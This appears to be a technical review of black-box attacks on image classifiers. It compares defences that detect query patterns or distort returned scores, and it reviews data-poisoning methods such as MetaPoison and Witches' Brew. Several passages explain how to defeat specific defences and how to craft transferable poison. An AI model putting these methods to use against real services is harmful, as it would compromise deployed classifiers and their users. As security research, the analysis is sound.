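In one round of HopSkipJump, the attacker may send 100 noisy copies of one picture. In a graph that links similar queries, these copies form a star around that picture. The attacker then takes a step and sends noisy copies of the new picture, so the graph grows into a chain of stars. Pictures from unrelated customers don't form this pattern. Even if OARS keeps the similarity of each pair below the threshold for a match, the attacker's pictures are still more alike than ordinary queries, so the chain remains visible.

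A statistical test of similarity first removes most benign queries. A neural network that takes graphs as input then examines the structure of the remaining queries. The system keeps only suspicious graphs and clears them periodically to limit storage.

Li and colleagues tested QPA on four image datasets with six attacks.

| Defence | Success rate of OARS |
|---|---|
| PIHA, another detector of similar queries | 87.72% |
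| Blacklight | 77.63% |
| QPA | 4.08% |

They also report that QPA wrongly flagged only 0.04% of innocent queries. A service with a million such queries a day would still reject about 400 of them. QPA also handled up to 7.67 times as many queries per second as the older systems.

OARS targets defences that compare one query with another, so its low success rate against QPA doesn't show how well an attack built to disguise the graph would do. Such an attack might send many unrelated pictures between the real queries or vary the number of noisy copies. This should be harder than what OARS does, because the attacker would have to hide a pattern across hundreds of pictures.

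A 2025 detector by Park and colleagues examines the updates between queries. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) note that detecting attacks from past queries limits how many queries an attacker can make, and so favours attacks that need few. Their defence instead alters the returned scores.

### Why noise slows a score-based attack

Suppose a change to a picture lowers the margin by 0.001, and the defender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each returned margin. The attacker compares two noisy values, so the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014, which is 14 times the effect the attacker wants to detect. A single comparison therefore gives the right answer only 52.8% of the time.

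The attacker can repeat each query and take the average. Averaging k answers divides the noise by √k.

| Answers averaged for each picture | Noise in the difference | Chance of a correct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0141 | 52.8% |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 58.8% |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 76.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 98.7% |

With 10,000 queries, an attacker who averages 100 answers per change can test only about 100 changes, and misjudges a quarter of them. Making larger changes to the picture takes fewer queries. If a change moves the margin by 0.03 instead of 0.001, one comparison is right about 98% of the time.

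### Random Noise Defense

Qin and colleagues' Random Noise Defense adds noise to the picture before the model classifies it. For an input x, the model returns its scores for x + νv, where v is Gaussian noise drawn anew for each query and ν sets its size. To test a direction u, the attacker also moves the picture by σu, so how well the defense works depends mainly on the ratio of ν to σ.

If the margin is roughly linear near the picture, an attacker who compares the picture with a copy moved in a random direction has an arctan(√2 ν/σ)/π chance of getting the wrong result, where ν/σ is the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's step and the angle is in radians. The chance is 4.5% if the noise is a tenth of the step, 30% if they are equal, and 49% if the noise is 20 times as large.

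Qin and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the probability of a wrong comparison, and this limit increases with ν. Fu and colleagues object that a defender needs a lower limit. An upper limit of 40%, for example, would still hold if the attacker never erred.

In the experiments, averaging helped some attacks much more than others. The table shows failure rates on ImageNet with ν = 0.02 and 10,000 queries per picture, including the repeats.

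| Attack | No repeats | 5 answers averaged | 10 answers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| SignHunter | 53.2% | 45.6% | 43.1% |
| Square Attack | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |

NES used a σ of 0.001, a twentieth of the defender's noise. Averaging ten answers left too much noise and allowed only a tenth as many steps. Even with ten times the budget, NES failed on 69.1% of pictures. Square Attack makes larger changes, so it gained more from less noisy answers than it lost from taking fewer steps. However many answers an attacker averages, the result is the average score over noisy copies of the picture, which can differ from the score for the original.

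NES could also counter the defense's noise by taking larger steps. On a CIFAR-10 model, it almost never failed when its step size σ and the noise level ν were both 0.01. After Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and the number of repeats for each attack, Square Attack failed on 10.1% of images against a defended ResNet-50, and NES failed on 24.5%. The noise lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images from 74.9% to 73.0%.

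Noise was more useful on an adversarially trained model, which tolerates it better. Noise with ν at 0.05 raised Square Attack's failure rate from 15.9% to 38.6%, while accuracy on unattacked inputs fell from 61.6% to 58.2%.

### Bending the margin to mislead the search

A defender can avoid losing accuracy by changing the scores after the model has chosen its label. AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), from 2022, does this without random noise. It computes margins from logits rather than probabilities, so they can be much larger than 1.

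The simplest version, AAA-linear, divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order of the values within each interval. With τ = 6, a true margin m between 6 and 12 becomes 18 − m. A picture with a margin of 11 gets a returned margin of 7, and a better adversarial picture with a margin of 8 gets 10. An ordinary attacker sees the margin rise and discards the better picture.

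An attacker who knows this can look for higher returned margins. A second version, AAA-sine, therefore replaces the straight lines with a wave, which rises in some places and falls in others. Fu and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues both defeated it by lowering the returned margin until several attempts in a row failed, then raising it until that stopped working too, and continuing to alternate. Dashtbani and colleagues call this the Pendulum attack. On a CIFAR-10 model protected by AAA-sine, it increased Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the mean number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946.

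### How Dashed Line Defense sets its traps

On any smooth stretch of AAA's curve, one of the two directions works. Fu and colleagues' Dashed Line Defense breaks the curve into pieces so small that neither direction works for long. It also uses intervals of length τ, but each has an upper and a lower branch. If b is the start of the interval, the returned margin for a true margin m is

upper branch: b + hτ + (1 − h)(m − b)

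lower branch: b + hτ − h(m − b)

Here h is a number between 0 and 1 that sets where the branches meet. As the true margin shrinks, the returned margin shrinks on the upper branch and grows on the lower one. The defence switches between the branches in narrow stripes, each covering 2% of the interval in the main experiments.

With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, an attacker who starts at a true margin of 10.9 might see the following values:

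| True margin | Branch | Returned margin | Attacker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9 | upper | 11.23 | start |
| 10.6 | upper | 11.02 | keep |
| 10.5 | lower | 6.45 | keep |
| 9.1 | lower | 6.87 | discard |
| 8.0 | upper | 9.20 | discard |
| 11.0 | lower | 6.30 | keep |

After landing on the lower branch at 10.5, the attacker rejects every better picture in the interval and accepts a worse one. It can make progress only by bringing the true margin below 6 in a single step. Looking for higher values instead helps only briefly, because the attacker soon lands on the upper branch, where higher values mean worse pictures.

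The defence changes only the top class's score and never lowers it below the second class's, so the label stays the same. The scores can still change a lot. For example, with two classes and a true margin of 0.5, the model gives its top class a probability of 62%, but with the settings above, the user sees 90%.

### What the guarantee covers

Fu and colleagues proved their guarantee for a version that picks the upper branch at random with probability p. If one step can change the margin by less than c, an ordinary search succeeds with a probability of at most

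p^⌊(τ − c)/c⌋

even with unlimited queries. The brackets mean rounding down. To cross an interval in small steps, the attacker has to land inside it many times, and each landing has to be on the upper branch. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and c = 0.5, that means at least 11 lucky landings, and the chance of success is at most 1 in 2,048. If one step can change the margin by up to 3, the limit is 50%.

The proof also requires the original picture to have a margin of at least τ. Many pictures in the experiments can't have met these conditions, because ordinary Square Attack still fooled a WideResNet-50 protected by the random version on 29.8% of them. Square Attack makes large changes, which can quickly move the margin across an interval.

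For an attacker who alternates directions, the proof gives only a minimum expected number of reversals, which is five in the example with c = 0.5. This makes the attack slower but doesn't rule out success.

Random branches are also easier to bypass. An attacker who repeats a query eventually sees both values, and their difference is m − b. If the true margin is 7, for example, the values are 8.5 and 7.5, so the margin is 1 above the start of its interval. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend fixed stripes, which always give the same answer for the same picture.

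But the fixed version has a similar weakness. Its two branches never overlap, although Fu and colleagues write that the attacker can't tell which branch a returned margin comes from. Between 6 and 12, all values below 7.8 come from the lower branch and all values above it from the upper one. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore undo the change without knowing where the stripes are. For example, a returned margin of 6.45 must be on the lower branch, so the true margin is 6 + (7.8 − 6.45)/0.3 = 10.5. The attacker would then have the same information as on an undefended model, so the defence depends on keeping its settings secret.

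### Results against four search tactics

None of the attacks in Fu and colleagues' experiments used that calculation. They ran Square Attack with four ways of deciding which images to keep: the ordinary rule; alternating directions; accepting worse images with a fixed probability; and simulated annealing, which accepts worse images less often as the search continues. The limit was ε = 0.05, with 2,500 queries per image. The table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images that it classified correctly before the attack.

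| Tactic | No defence | Random noise, ν = 0.02 | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Alternating | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Fixed probability | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line Defense had the best worst case on this model, at 60.9%, and on the other two, at 66.3% and 81.4%. The stripes matter for this result because when the upper branch covered less than 1.5% of each interval, the curve was close to AAA-linear and alternating directions worked again.

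However, the worst case comes from simulated annealing, an attack that is weak even without a defence. It left the undefended model with an accuracy of 58.1%, so Dashed Line Defense added only 2.8 percentage points. On the other two models, the defence added 4.8 and 3.4 points. The attack loses most of its strength by accepting so many bad pictures, and the defence weakens it only slightly further. A search that escaped the traps while wasting fewer steps could therefore push accuracy well below 60.9%.

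Fu and colleagues used only Square Attack, because the bandit attack and SignHunter were too weak in their first tests to give meaningful results.

### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues' Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by a new random number m for each query, for example between 0.5 and 10. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too, but the scaling raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power m. If the unscaled probabilities are 67% and 33%, their ratio is 2. With m = 0.5, the ratio becomes 1.4 and the margin between the probabilities shrinks from 0.33 to 0.17. With m = 5, the ratio becomes 32 and the margin grows to 0.94.

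A search that keeps the lowest margin seen so far soon gets stuck on a picture that happened to get a small m. On ResNet-50, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 59.6%. With a wider range of m, between 0.5 and 1,000, it fell to 48.5%, and successful attacks took only 14 queries on average, which suggests that the attack either worked almost at once or stalled.

Averaging helped the attacker less against Random Logit Scaling than against random noise. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 steps, averaging ten answers raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% against Random Logit Scaling with the narrower range, and from 57.0% to 74.2% against noise with ν = 0.02.

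But an attacker who sees the logits doesn't need to average. Suppose the top three logits are 6, 5 and 2. The top class leads the second by 1 and the third by 4, a ratio of 0.25. If m is 3, the logits become 18, 15 and 6, and the leads become 3 and 12, which give the same ratio. The random number cancels out, and the ratio reaches zero exactly when the top two classes tie, so an attacker could minimise it instead of the margin. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, so their averaging test probably understates what an informed attacker could do.

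Altering the scores can also make them less reliable for users. A well-calibrated model that reports 80% confidence, for example, is right about 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range of m and to 4.5% with the wider one. Random noise with ν = 0.02 also gave 4.5%, while AAA-sine, which includes a correction for calibration, lowered the gap to 2.2%.

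### Gradient Confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses the model's own gradients to choose misleading scores. For each query, the defence calculates the direction of the true margin's gradient, then looks for nearby probabilities that would make the gradient appear to point elsewhere. The top label stays the same, and each answer takes about 15% longer.

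The table shows their comparison of the two defences, with at most 1,000 queries per picture.

| | Random Logit Scaling | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| Average total change in the probabilities, ImageNet | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Success of ordinary Square Attack, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| Success with ten answers averaged, ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 36.2% | 24.0% |
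| Success with alternating directions, ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 23.6% | 30.1% |

Gradient Confusion gives better protection in most rows but distorts the scores more. Its total change of 0.58 means that 29 percentage points of probability move from some classes to others on average. The 0.58 exceeds the limit of 0.5 that Javeri and colleagues set, probably because the method rescales the probabilities after applying the limit. They measured the size of the distortion but not calibration, so their results don't show how often a prediction with a reported confidence of 80% would be right.

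The averaging test is weak evidence about Gradient Confusion, which always returns the same answer for the same picture, so nine of the ten averaged queries add no information. The 30.1% success rate for alternating directions is more relevant, but ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of pictures against the same model under an ℓ∞ limit. If the adaptive tests used that limit too, which Javeri and colleagues don't specify, the adaptive attacks were weaker than the ordinary one and 30.1% isn't the worst case.

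It's also unclear why the defence works as well as it does. On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the apparent slope differed in direction from the true one by 25 to 28 degrees on average. For small random changes, an attacker misled by 28 degrees makes the wrong decision in 28/180, or about 16%, of cases. NES makes progress even with estimates that are 89 degrees off. Square Attack's large changes may matter more than the slope at one point. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that their angle measurements don't establish the cause.

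### What these defences leave open

Dashed Line Defense, Random Logit Scaling and Gradient Confusion all leave the predicted label unchanged, so they have no effect on an attack that uses only the label. The best label-only attack in the ADBA tests needed about nine times as many queries as the score-based Square Attack on the same type of model. At Google's price, hiding or falsifying the scores therefore raises the cost of an attack only from about 11 cents to about a dollar. The accuracy figures in tests of these defences apply only to attacks that use the scores.

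Label-only attacks send more similar pictures than score-based attacks, and three of the five attacks that Blacklight detected were label-only. An operator could combine altered scores with a query history, so that an attacker who switches to a label-only attack becomes easier to detect. OARS would still threaten such a system, because it works with label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump.

A transfer attack avoids both kinds of defence because it sends the target only one picture. A detector has no earlier attack query to match it with, and the attacker doesn't need a score. Qin and colleagues exclude transfer attacks from their analysis, and Blacklight suggests adding adversarial training against them. Attacks that combine a surrogate with a few queries are nearly as hard to detect. Most untargeted BASES attacks, for example, succeeded on the first query, before a detector could compare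 it with another.

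## Poisoning through a surrogate model

An attacker who poisons training data has to prepare the poison before the victim trains the model, and so cannot query the finished model. Cinà and colleagues wrote in their 2022 survey that most black-box poisoning attacks relied on surrogate models and transfer instead.

The survey covers more than 100 papers from 15 years and focuses on image classifiers that one organisation trains on data it has collected. Cinà and colleagues don't put a number on "most", and their remark is about published research, not what criminals do. They also point out that "black-box" is a loose label here, because the attacker may know nothing about the target's parameters but usually has data similar to the victim's to train the surrogate on.

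### The two-level problem

Write D for the clean training data, D_p for the poison and θ for the model's parameters. The attacker's problem is

choose D_p to maximise A(θ*), where θ* minimises L(D ∪ D_p, θ)

Here L is the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits its training data, and A measures how well the attack has worked. The attacker controls only D_p, and the victim finds θ* by training. If the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy, A is the model's loss on clean test inputs. If they want a particular picture of a bird labelled "dog", A is high when the model gives that label. The attacker must also stay within limits, such as changing at most 1% of the training images and no pixel value by more than ε.

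A spam filter might score every message from 0 to 10 and block those above a threshold. In training, it sets the threshold halfway between the average scores of the legitimate and the spam messages. With legitimate messages at 1, 2 and 3 and spam at 7, 8 and 9, the threshold is 5. The attacker wants to deliver a message that scores 5.5. If they add a training message that scores 4 and is labelled legitimate, the threshold rises only to 5.25. If the added message scores 10 instead, the threshold rises to 6 and the filter lets the attacker's message through.

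In this filter, θ* is just the threshold, which can be calculated with a formula. No such formula exists for a neural network, so to find the exact effect of a new D_p, the attacker has to train a network on it. The network from the previous trial can't replace it because it was trained on different data. In evasion, θ stays the same, so each trial takes a single prediction.

The exact gradient for a poisoning attack is hard to compute even when the attacker knows everything about the target. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact gradient of A with respect to a poison point, which accounts for how θ* shifts as the point changes. Computing it involves inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. For a network with a million parameters, the matrix would have 10¹² entries and take up four terabytes at four bytes per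 entry. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Attacks on neural networks therefore use approximations, even in white-box tests.

### What one trial costs

An evasion attack with 10,000 trials, the usual query budget in tests of such attacks, takes 100 seconds at 10 milliseconds per prediction. A poisoning attack with the same number of trials takes about 417 days if each trial requires an hour of training and the trials run one after another. An attacker who could train 100 models at once would finish in just over four days, but would still pay for 10,000 hours of computing.

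The argument depends on both the time per trial and the number of trials. If a small model trains in one second, an attacker can run 10,000 trials in under three hours. Even at an hour per trial, an attack that needed only 11 trials would take 11 hours. Eleven is the median number of queries for Square Attack on ResNet-50, though there is no reason to expect poisoning to need so few. Some attackers do poison by querying, for example with ZO-Min-Max, an optimisation method that uses only function values, or in attacks on recommender systems.

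Cinà and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues, who found that computing or estimating the gradient for poison points in larger networks can take a lot of computation and many queries. This may be why attackers prefer surrogates, but that is an inference.

### Obstacles that faster training would not remove

The victim decides when to train, so an attacker whose victim retrains once a month gets twelve trials a year, however fast training is. The attacker also sees no predictions until the victim has collected the data, trained the model and deployed it. There may be only one trial, for instance if the victim collects the data once or notices something odd and removes the attacker's images.

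These are arguments about how organisations work, not experimental findings. The best-known tests of poisoning on a commercial service can't settle them, because the researchers acted as both attacker and victim and could start training whenever they liked.

The effect of randomness in training, by contrast, is visible in experiments. Networks start from random parameters and train on images in random order, so the same poison may work in one training run and fail in the next. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) trained five models on one poisoned dataset using Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models on data that customers upload. The attack succeeded on one of the five models.

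Randomness in training increases the number of runs an attacker needs to compare two poisons. Suppose one poison works in 20% of training runs and another in 30%. If the attacker learns only whether each run succeeded, they need about 150 runs with each poison before the expected difference is twice its standard error. At an hour per run, the 300 runs would take more than twelve days. Confidence scores for the target picture would reduce the number of runs, since they show partial progress. An attacker with a surrogate faces the same randomness in the victim's training, but can average over many surrogate training runs in private.

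### MetaPoison: looking two steps ahead

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, avoided complete retraining by checking how the poison affects only the next two steps of training. The attack alters pictures of dogs so slightly that they still look normal and keep their correct label. A network trained on them should then label one particular bird "dog", although nobody has altered the picture of the bird. It works as follows:

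1. Train 24 surrogate networks and stop each after a different number of epochs (passes through the training data), so that together they represent different stages of training.
2. Copy each surrogate and train the copy for two more steps on data that include the poison.
3. Measure how close each copy is to labelling the bird "dog", and average the results.
4. Work backwards through the two steps to find how each poison pixel affected this average, and adjust the pixels within the permitted limits.
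5. Train the original surrogates for one more epoch on clean data, restart any that have reached the last epoch with new random parameters, and return to step 2.

The attacker repeats this loop 60 times. It uses a variety of surrogates because poison made on a single network suited that network at that epoch and failed to steer newly initialised ones. Simulating more training steps wouldn't necessarily help. An earlier method followed 60 to 200 steps, and Huang and colleagues argue that such exact calculations overfit the poison to one random course of training.

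Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison takes as much computation as about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. Huang and colleagues trained each victim model for 200 epochs, so the attack is equivalent to about 45 complete trainings. Making 500 poison images took around six hours on one graphics card.

They tested the attack on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255, apart from a small shift in colour. For each of ten target birds, they trained six networks from different random starting points. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 72% of the ResNet20 networks. In a separate test, the victim only retrained an existing network, and the attacker knew its starting parameters. There, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with about 25 poisoned images.

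Poison images made on ResNet20 also worked on two quite different architectures, succeeding more than 70% of the time. Images made on one of those, VGG13, did much worse on ResNet20. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network and may have kept the poison from fitting one surrogate too closely.

### Witches' Brew: imitating the gradient of a mislabelled picture

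An attacker could most easily make a network call an otter a Labrador by adding the otter's picture to the training data with the label "Labrador". Each training step would then adjust the parameters to fit the wrong label. Geiping and colleagues assume that the attacker can't do this, and instead alter real pictures of Labradors so that training on them pushes the parameters in the same direction.

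Write g for the gradient of the loss on the otter with the wrong label, and p for the sum of the gradients on the poisoned Labradors with their correct label. Both are taken with respect to the network's parameters. The attacker minimises

B = 1 − cos(g, p)

Suppose a network has only two parameters and g is (3, 4). If the unaltered Labradors give a gradient of (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and B is 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, a training step changes the parameters by (−0.04, +0.03), which has almost no effect on the loss for labelling the otter "Labrador". If the attacker can change the Labradors' gradient to (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and B falls to 0.04. The step is then (−0.04, −0.03), which lowers that loss by about 0.24, although the victim thinks they are only training on Labradors.

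The attacker needs only one surrogate, which can be a pretrained network from the internet, and leaves its parameters unchanged. They start from random perturbations and adjust them 250 times to reduce B, clipping them each time so that no pixel changes by more than ε. They do this from eight starting points and keep the result with the lowest B. On ImageNet this took less than four hours on a graphics card, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days.

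They also proved that the otter's loss falls throughout training if the two gradients stay aligned and the victim's steps are small enough. However, the attacker aligns the gradients only for the surrogate's parameters, and the victim's network passes through many others. In one test on a ResNet-18, the average alignment did stay positive throughout training on poisoned data, but was negative on clean data.

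Many victims randomly shift, crop and flip their training images, which can make the poison less effective. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 16 steps and 1% of the images poisoned, the attack always succeeded when the victim did not alter the images this way, but only 32.5% of the time when it did. The success rate rose to 91.3% when the attacker applied similar random changes while making the poison. A poison can therefore fail even when the surrogate and the victim share an architecture, because the victim prepares its images differently.

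Filtering the training data didn't help much against this attack. When Geiping and colleagues poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10, a filter removed the 500 most unusual images, of which 248 were poisoned. If the filter searched only the affected class, where 2,000 of 5,000 images were poisoned, removing 500 at random would have caught about 200. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one image, brought the attack's success rate below 15% but lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

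### Two tests on Google Cloud AutoML

Both groups also tested their poisoned data on Cloud AutoML, which hides the architecture and training procedure from its customers. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog images they had altered using ResNet20, and trained 20 models, two for each target bird image. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a slightly reduced ImageNet with Labrador images they had altered using ResNet-18, and trained five models with one otter image as the target.

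| | MetaPoison | Witches' Brew |
|---|---|---|
| Local test: share of all images changed | 1% | 0.05% |
| Local test: share of the poisoned class changed | 10% | about half |
| Local test: success rate | 72% | 80% |
| AutoML: share of all images changed | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| AutoML: share of the poisoned class changed | 5% | nearly all |
| AutoML: largest change to a pixel value | 8 steps, plus a colour shift | 32 steps |
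| AutoML: success | over 15% of 20 models | 1 of 5 models |

Witches' Brew needs far less poison than MetaPoison as a share of the whole training set, but far more as a share of the class it alters. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size, so 0.1% of its images is about as many as one class contains. To poison the AutoML model, the attacker had to alter nearly every Labrador image in the training data, whereas MetaPoison altered one in twenty dog images. Someone who can contribute only a few photographs of dogs couldn't carry out the AutoML attack.

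The attacks were less successful on the service than locally, although the amounts of poison differ too much for an exact comparison. Geiping and colleagues also had to allow changes four times as large as in their local test. In all five models, "Labrador" was among the five most likely labels for the otter, so the poison had an effect even when it didn't change the top label. But one success in five is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The local figure of 80% also comes from only ten networks, one for each of ten target pictures.

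In both experiments, the surrogates learned from essentially the same clean images as the victim. The tests therefore show that poison can transfer to a model whose architecture and training procedure are unknown, but they don't show whether it can transfer when the training data is also unknown. The researchers used AutoML's predictions only to measure success, not to improve the poison.

Someone planning to attack an AutoML customer could rent the same service and try out different poisons on it. Each of Huang and colleagues' models took one hour of computing on a single machine, so 10,000 trials would take 417 days. Geiping and colleagues used ten hours for each model, and at that rate the trials would take more than eleven years.

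### What helps poison to transfer

Demontis and colleagues looked for properties of the surrogate and the target that predict whether an attack will transfer. For a small perturbation under an ℓ2 limit, they showed that

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖g‖ × cos(g, ĝ)

In evasion, g is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ is the same gradient on the surrogate. A white-box attacker uses g, so the cosine is 1. If the surrogate's gradient is 60 degrees off, the cosine is 0.5 and the attack does half as much damage. The formula also applies to poisoning if g measures how changing a poison point affects the trained model's loss on clean data. Witches' Brew uses a different kind of alignment, in which the attacker aligns the gradients of two sets of pictures on one network.

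The size of the gradient g depends only on the target model. Models that fit their training data very closely tend to have larger gradients, which makes them more vulnerable to both white-box and transfer attacks. Developers can reduce a model's complexity through regularisation, for example by penalising large parameters during training.

Demontis and colleagues tested poison meant to lower overall accuracy. They trained classifiers on 500 handwritten digits, all eights and nines, and added up to 125 poison points, or 20% of the resulting training data. The surrogates were four kinds of simple classifier, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. Transferred poison came closer to the damage done by white-box poison when the surrogate's gradients better matched the target's. It sometimes did more damage, probably because the surrogate's smoother loss helped the search find a better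 solution.

The best surrogate for poisoning usually had about the same complexity as the target, although attacks built on simple surrogates sometimes transferred better to linear classifiers. Strongly regularised surrogates were generally best for evasion, whatever the target. Demontis and colleagues therefore advise a poisoner to find out how strongly the victim regularises the model and to match that in the surrogate. In a second test, with 300 photographs of faces, the surrogate's complexity made no significant difference on average, which they attribute to the small training set.

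Random forests, which combine many decision trees, resisted poison crafted on any of the surrogates well. Neural networks also resisted poison crafted on simple linear models. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these targets have enough capacity to memorise a few strange training points without changing their other predictions. They didn't use neural networks as surrogates, because nobody had an efficient way to craft this type of poison on them. Their advice on regularisation may therefore not apply to attacks such as MetaPoison, which aim at a single picture and use neural networks as surrogates.

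Demontis and colleagues also ruled out queries from the start, because they considered an attacker without query access the most realistic. Four of them later co-wrote the survey by Cinà and colleagues. Surrogates may therefore dominate the literature partly because of how researchers defined the problem, and not only because queries fail or take a lot of resources.

### Where transfer breaks down

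Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because each group chose its own models, targets and amounts of poison. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested existing attacks under the same conditions. They found that the attacks' success depended heavily on the set-up and concluded that the attacks may not work in realistic settings.

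The clearest failures involve feature collision, which attackers use when the victim takes a pretrained network and retrains only its last part. The pretrained part turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features. The attacker alters a picture x of a dog until its features nearly match those of the target bird z:

minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖²

Here φ is the pretrained part and δ is the perturbation. When the victim trains the last part to label the altered picture a dog, it also labels the bird a dog, because φ gives the two pictures almost the same features. If the victim uses a different φ, the features may no longer match, in which case the attack fails. The table shows CIFAR-10 results from the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. The first three attacks use feature collision or refinements of it, and the other two plant backdoors.

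| Attack | White-box success | Black-box success |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 7% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 5% | 6.5% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10% | 9.5% |

Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope use several surrogates at once, which was designed to make their poison transfer better, but in the black-box test they did little better than plain feature collision. The backdoor attacks had hardly worked even before this test, and they lost little or no effectiveness in it.

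Witches' Brew did better when the victim trained the whole network from scratch, but its results also depended heavily on the conditions. In Geiping and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with ε at 16 steps, it succeeded on 90% of ResNet-18 networks. On the benchmark, which used half that ε and a different set of targets, the rate was 45%. Poison made on ResNet-18 succeeded only 8% of the time on VGG11, an older architecture. The benchmark's results page gives 25% for a third network, MobileNetV2, while Geiping and colleagues report 36% for the same attack.

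With six surrogates, two of each architecture, the success rate on VGG11 rose from 8% to 35%. This approach is useful to an attacker who can guess which few architectures the victim might use. Because the surrogates now included VGG11, the result isn't evidence that the attack transfers to an unknown architecture.

Poison that works on one picture of the target may also fail on another. Witches' Brew and several similar attacks optimise the poison for one image file and test it on the same file. Cinà and colleagues object that an attacker often can't know that image in advance. In an example from Geiping and colleagues, the attacker wants a security scanner to classify a particular suitcase as safe. The scanner will take its own picture of the suitcase, at an angle and in lighting that the attacker doesn't control, and the poison may not work on that picture even if the surrogate is identical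 to the scanner's model.

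## Poisoning by queries, and poisoning that needs neither

Attackers who poison training data use surrogate models largely because the victim model's outputs arrive too late and too rarely to guide the attack. An attacker who can observe the model while it is still training may not have this problem, and an attacker whose poison is simple enough to need no optimisation doesn't have it either.

### ZO-Min-Max: changing the data during the fitting

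Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, a paper first posted in 2019, poisoned a logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Their method, ZO-Min-Max, avoids retraining the model for every trial. In the two-level problem, the attacker would normally try to raise the loss on clean test data. Here the attacker raises the training loss, which is the same quantity the victim lowers:

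maximise over x, minimise over θ: training loss(x, θ) + λ‖θ‖²

Here x is the perturbation the attacker adds to the poisoned examples, θ stands for the model's parameters, and the last term penalises large parameters. Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues (2020) write the poisoning problem in the same form in *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization*, but with a separate perturbation for each example.

Because one number serves both sides, the method can alternate between them:

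1. Measure the loss at the current x and at five nearby points in random directions. Estimate the gradient from the differences, much as NES does for an image, and move x a small step uphill, within the permitted range.
2. Measure the loss at the current θ and at five nearby parameter settings, and move θ a small step downhill.

The parameters don't have to settle before x changes again, so each round takes 12 loss measurements instead of a complete training run.

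Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 artificial examples with 100 features each, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a little noise, an example's class depended on whether its features added up to more than zero. They trained on 700 examples and added the same x to 15% of them, or 105, without changing the labels. Over 50,000 rounds, or about 600,000 loss measurements, the poison reduced average test accuracy across ten runs from 94% to below 70%. An attack with exact gradients did about as well.

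Five directions are enough because x has only 100 numbers. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.22, compared with 0.014 for a 50-direction NES estimate on Inception v3. Each feature of the poison could change by up to 2, so x could have a length of 20, while a typical example has a length of about 10. A filter for unusual training data might well catch the poison.

The convergence proof requires a loss with a single lowest point in θ, which a regularised logistic regression has and a neural network generally doesn't. Even then, more rounds don't shrink the part of the error bound that is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of directions, here 100/5.

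### What the attacker would have to observe

The attacker in this experiment needs the value of the training loss for any poison and any parameters they choose, but doesn't need to know the clean training data or the formula for the loss. To supply that value, the victim would have to put the altered examples into the training set, hold the parameters fixed and report the loss precisely enough to reveal tiny differences. The victim would then have to set the parameters to values the attacker requested and report the loss again.

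An ordinary prediction service does none of this. It returns predictions from a finished model, which reveal little about the loss on a private training set. Someone inside the training pipeline might have the necessary access, but an insider who can set the parameters could install bad ones directly. An outsider could run ZO-Min-Max on their own model and hope that the poison transfers, but that would be another surrogate attack, and because they own the model, they could calculate the gradients exactly instead of estimating them.

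ZO-Min-Max is therefore only formally an exception to the claim by Cinà and colleagues. The experiment shows that loss values can replace gradients on a small problem, but not that an outsider could obtain those values.

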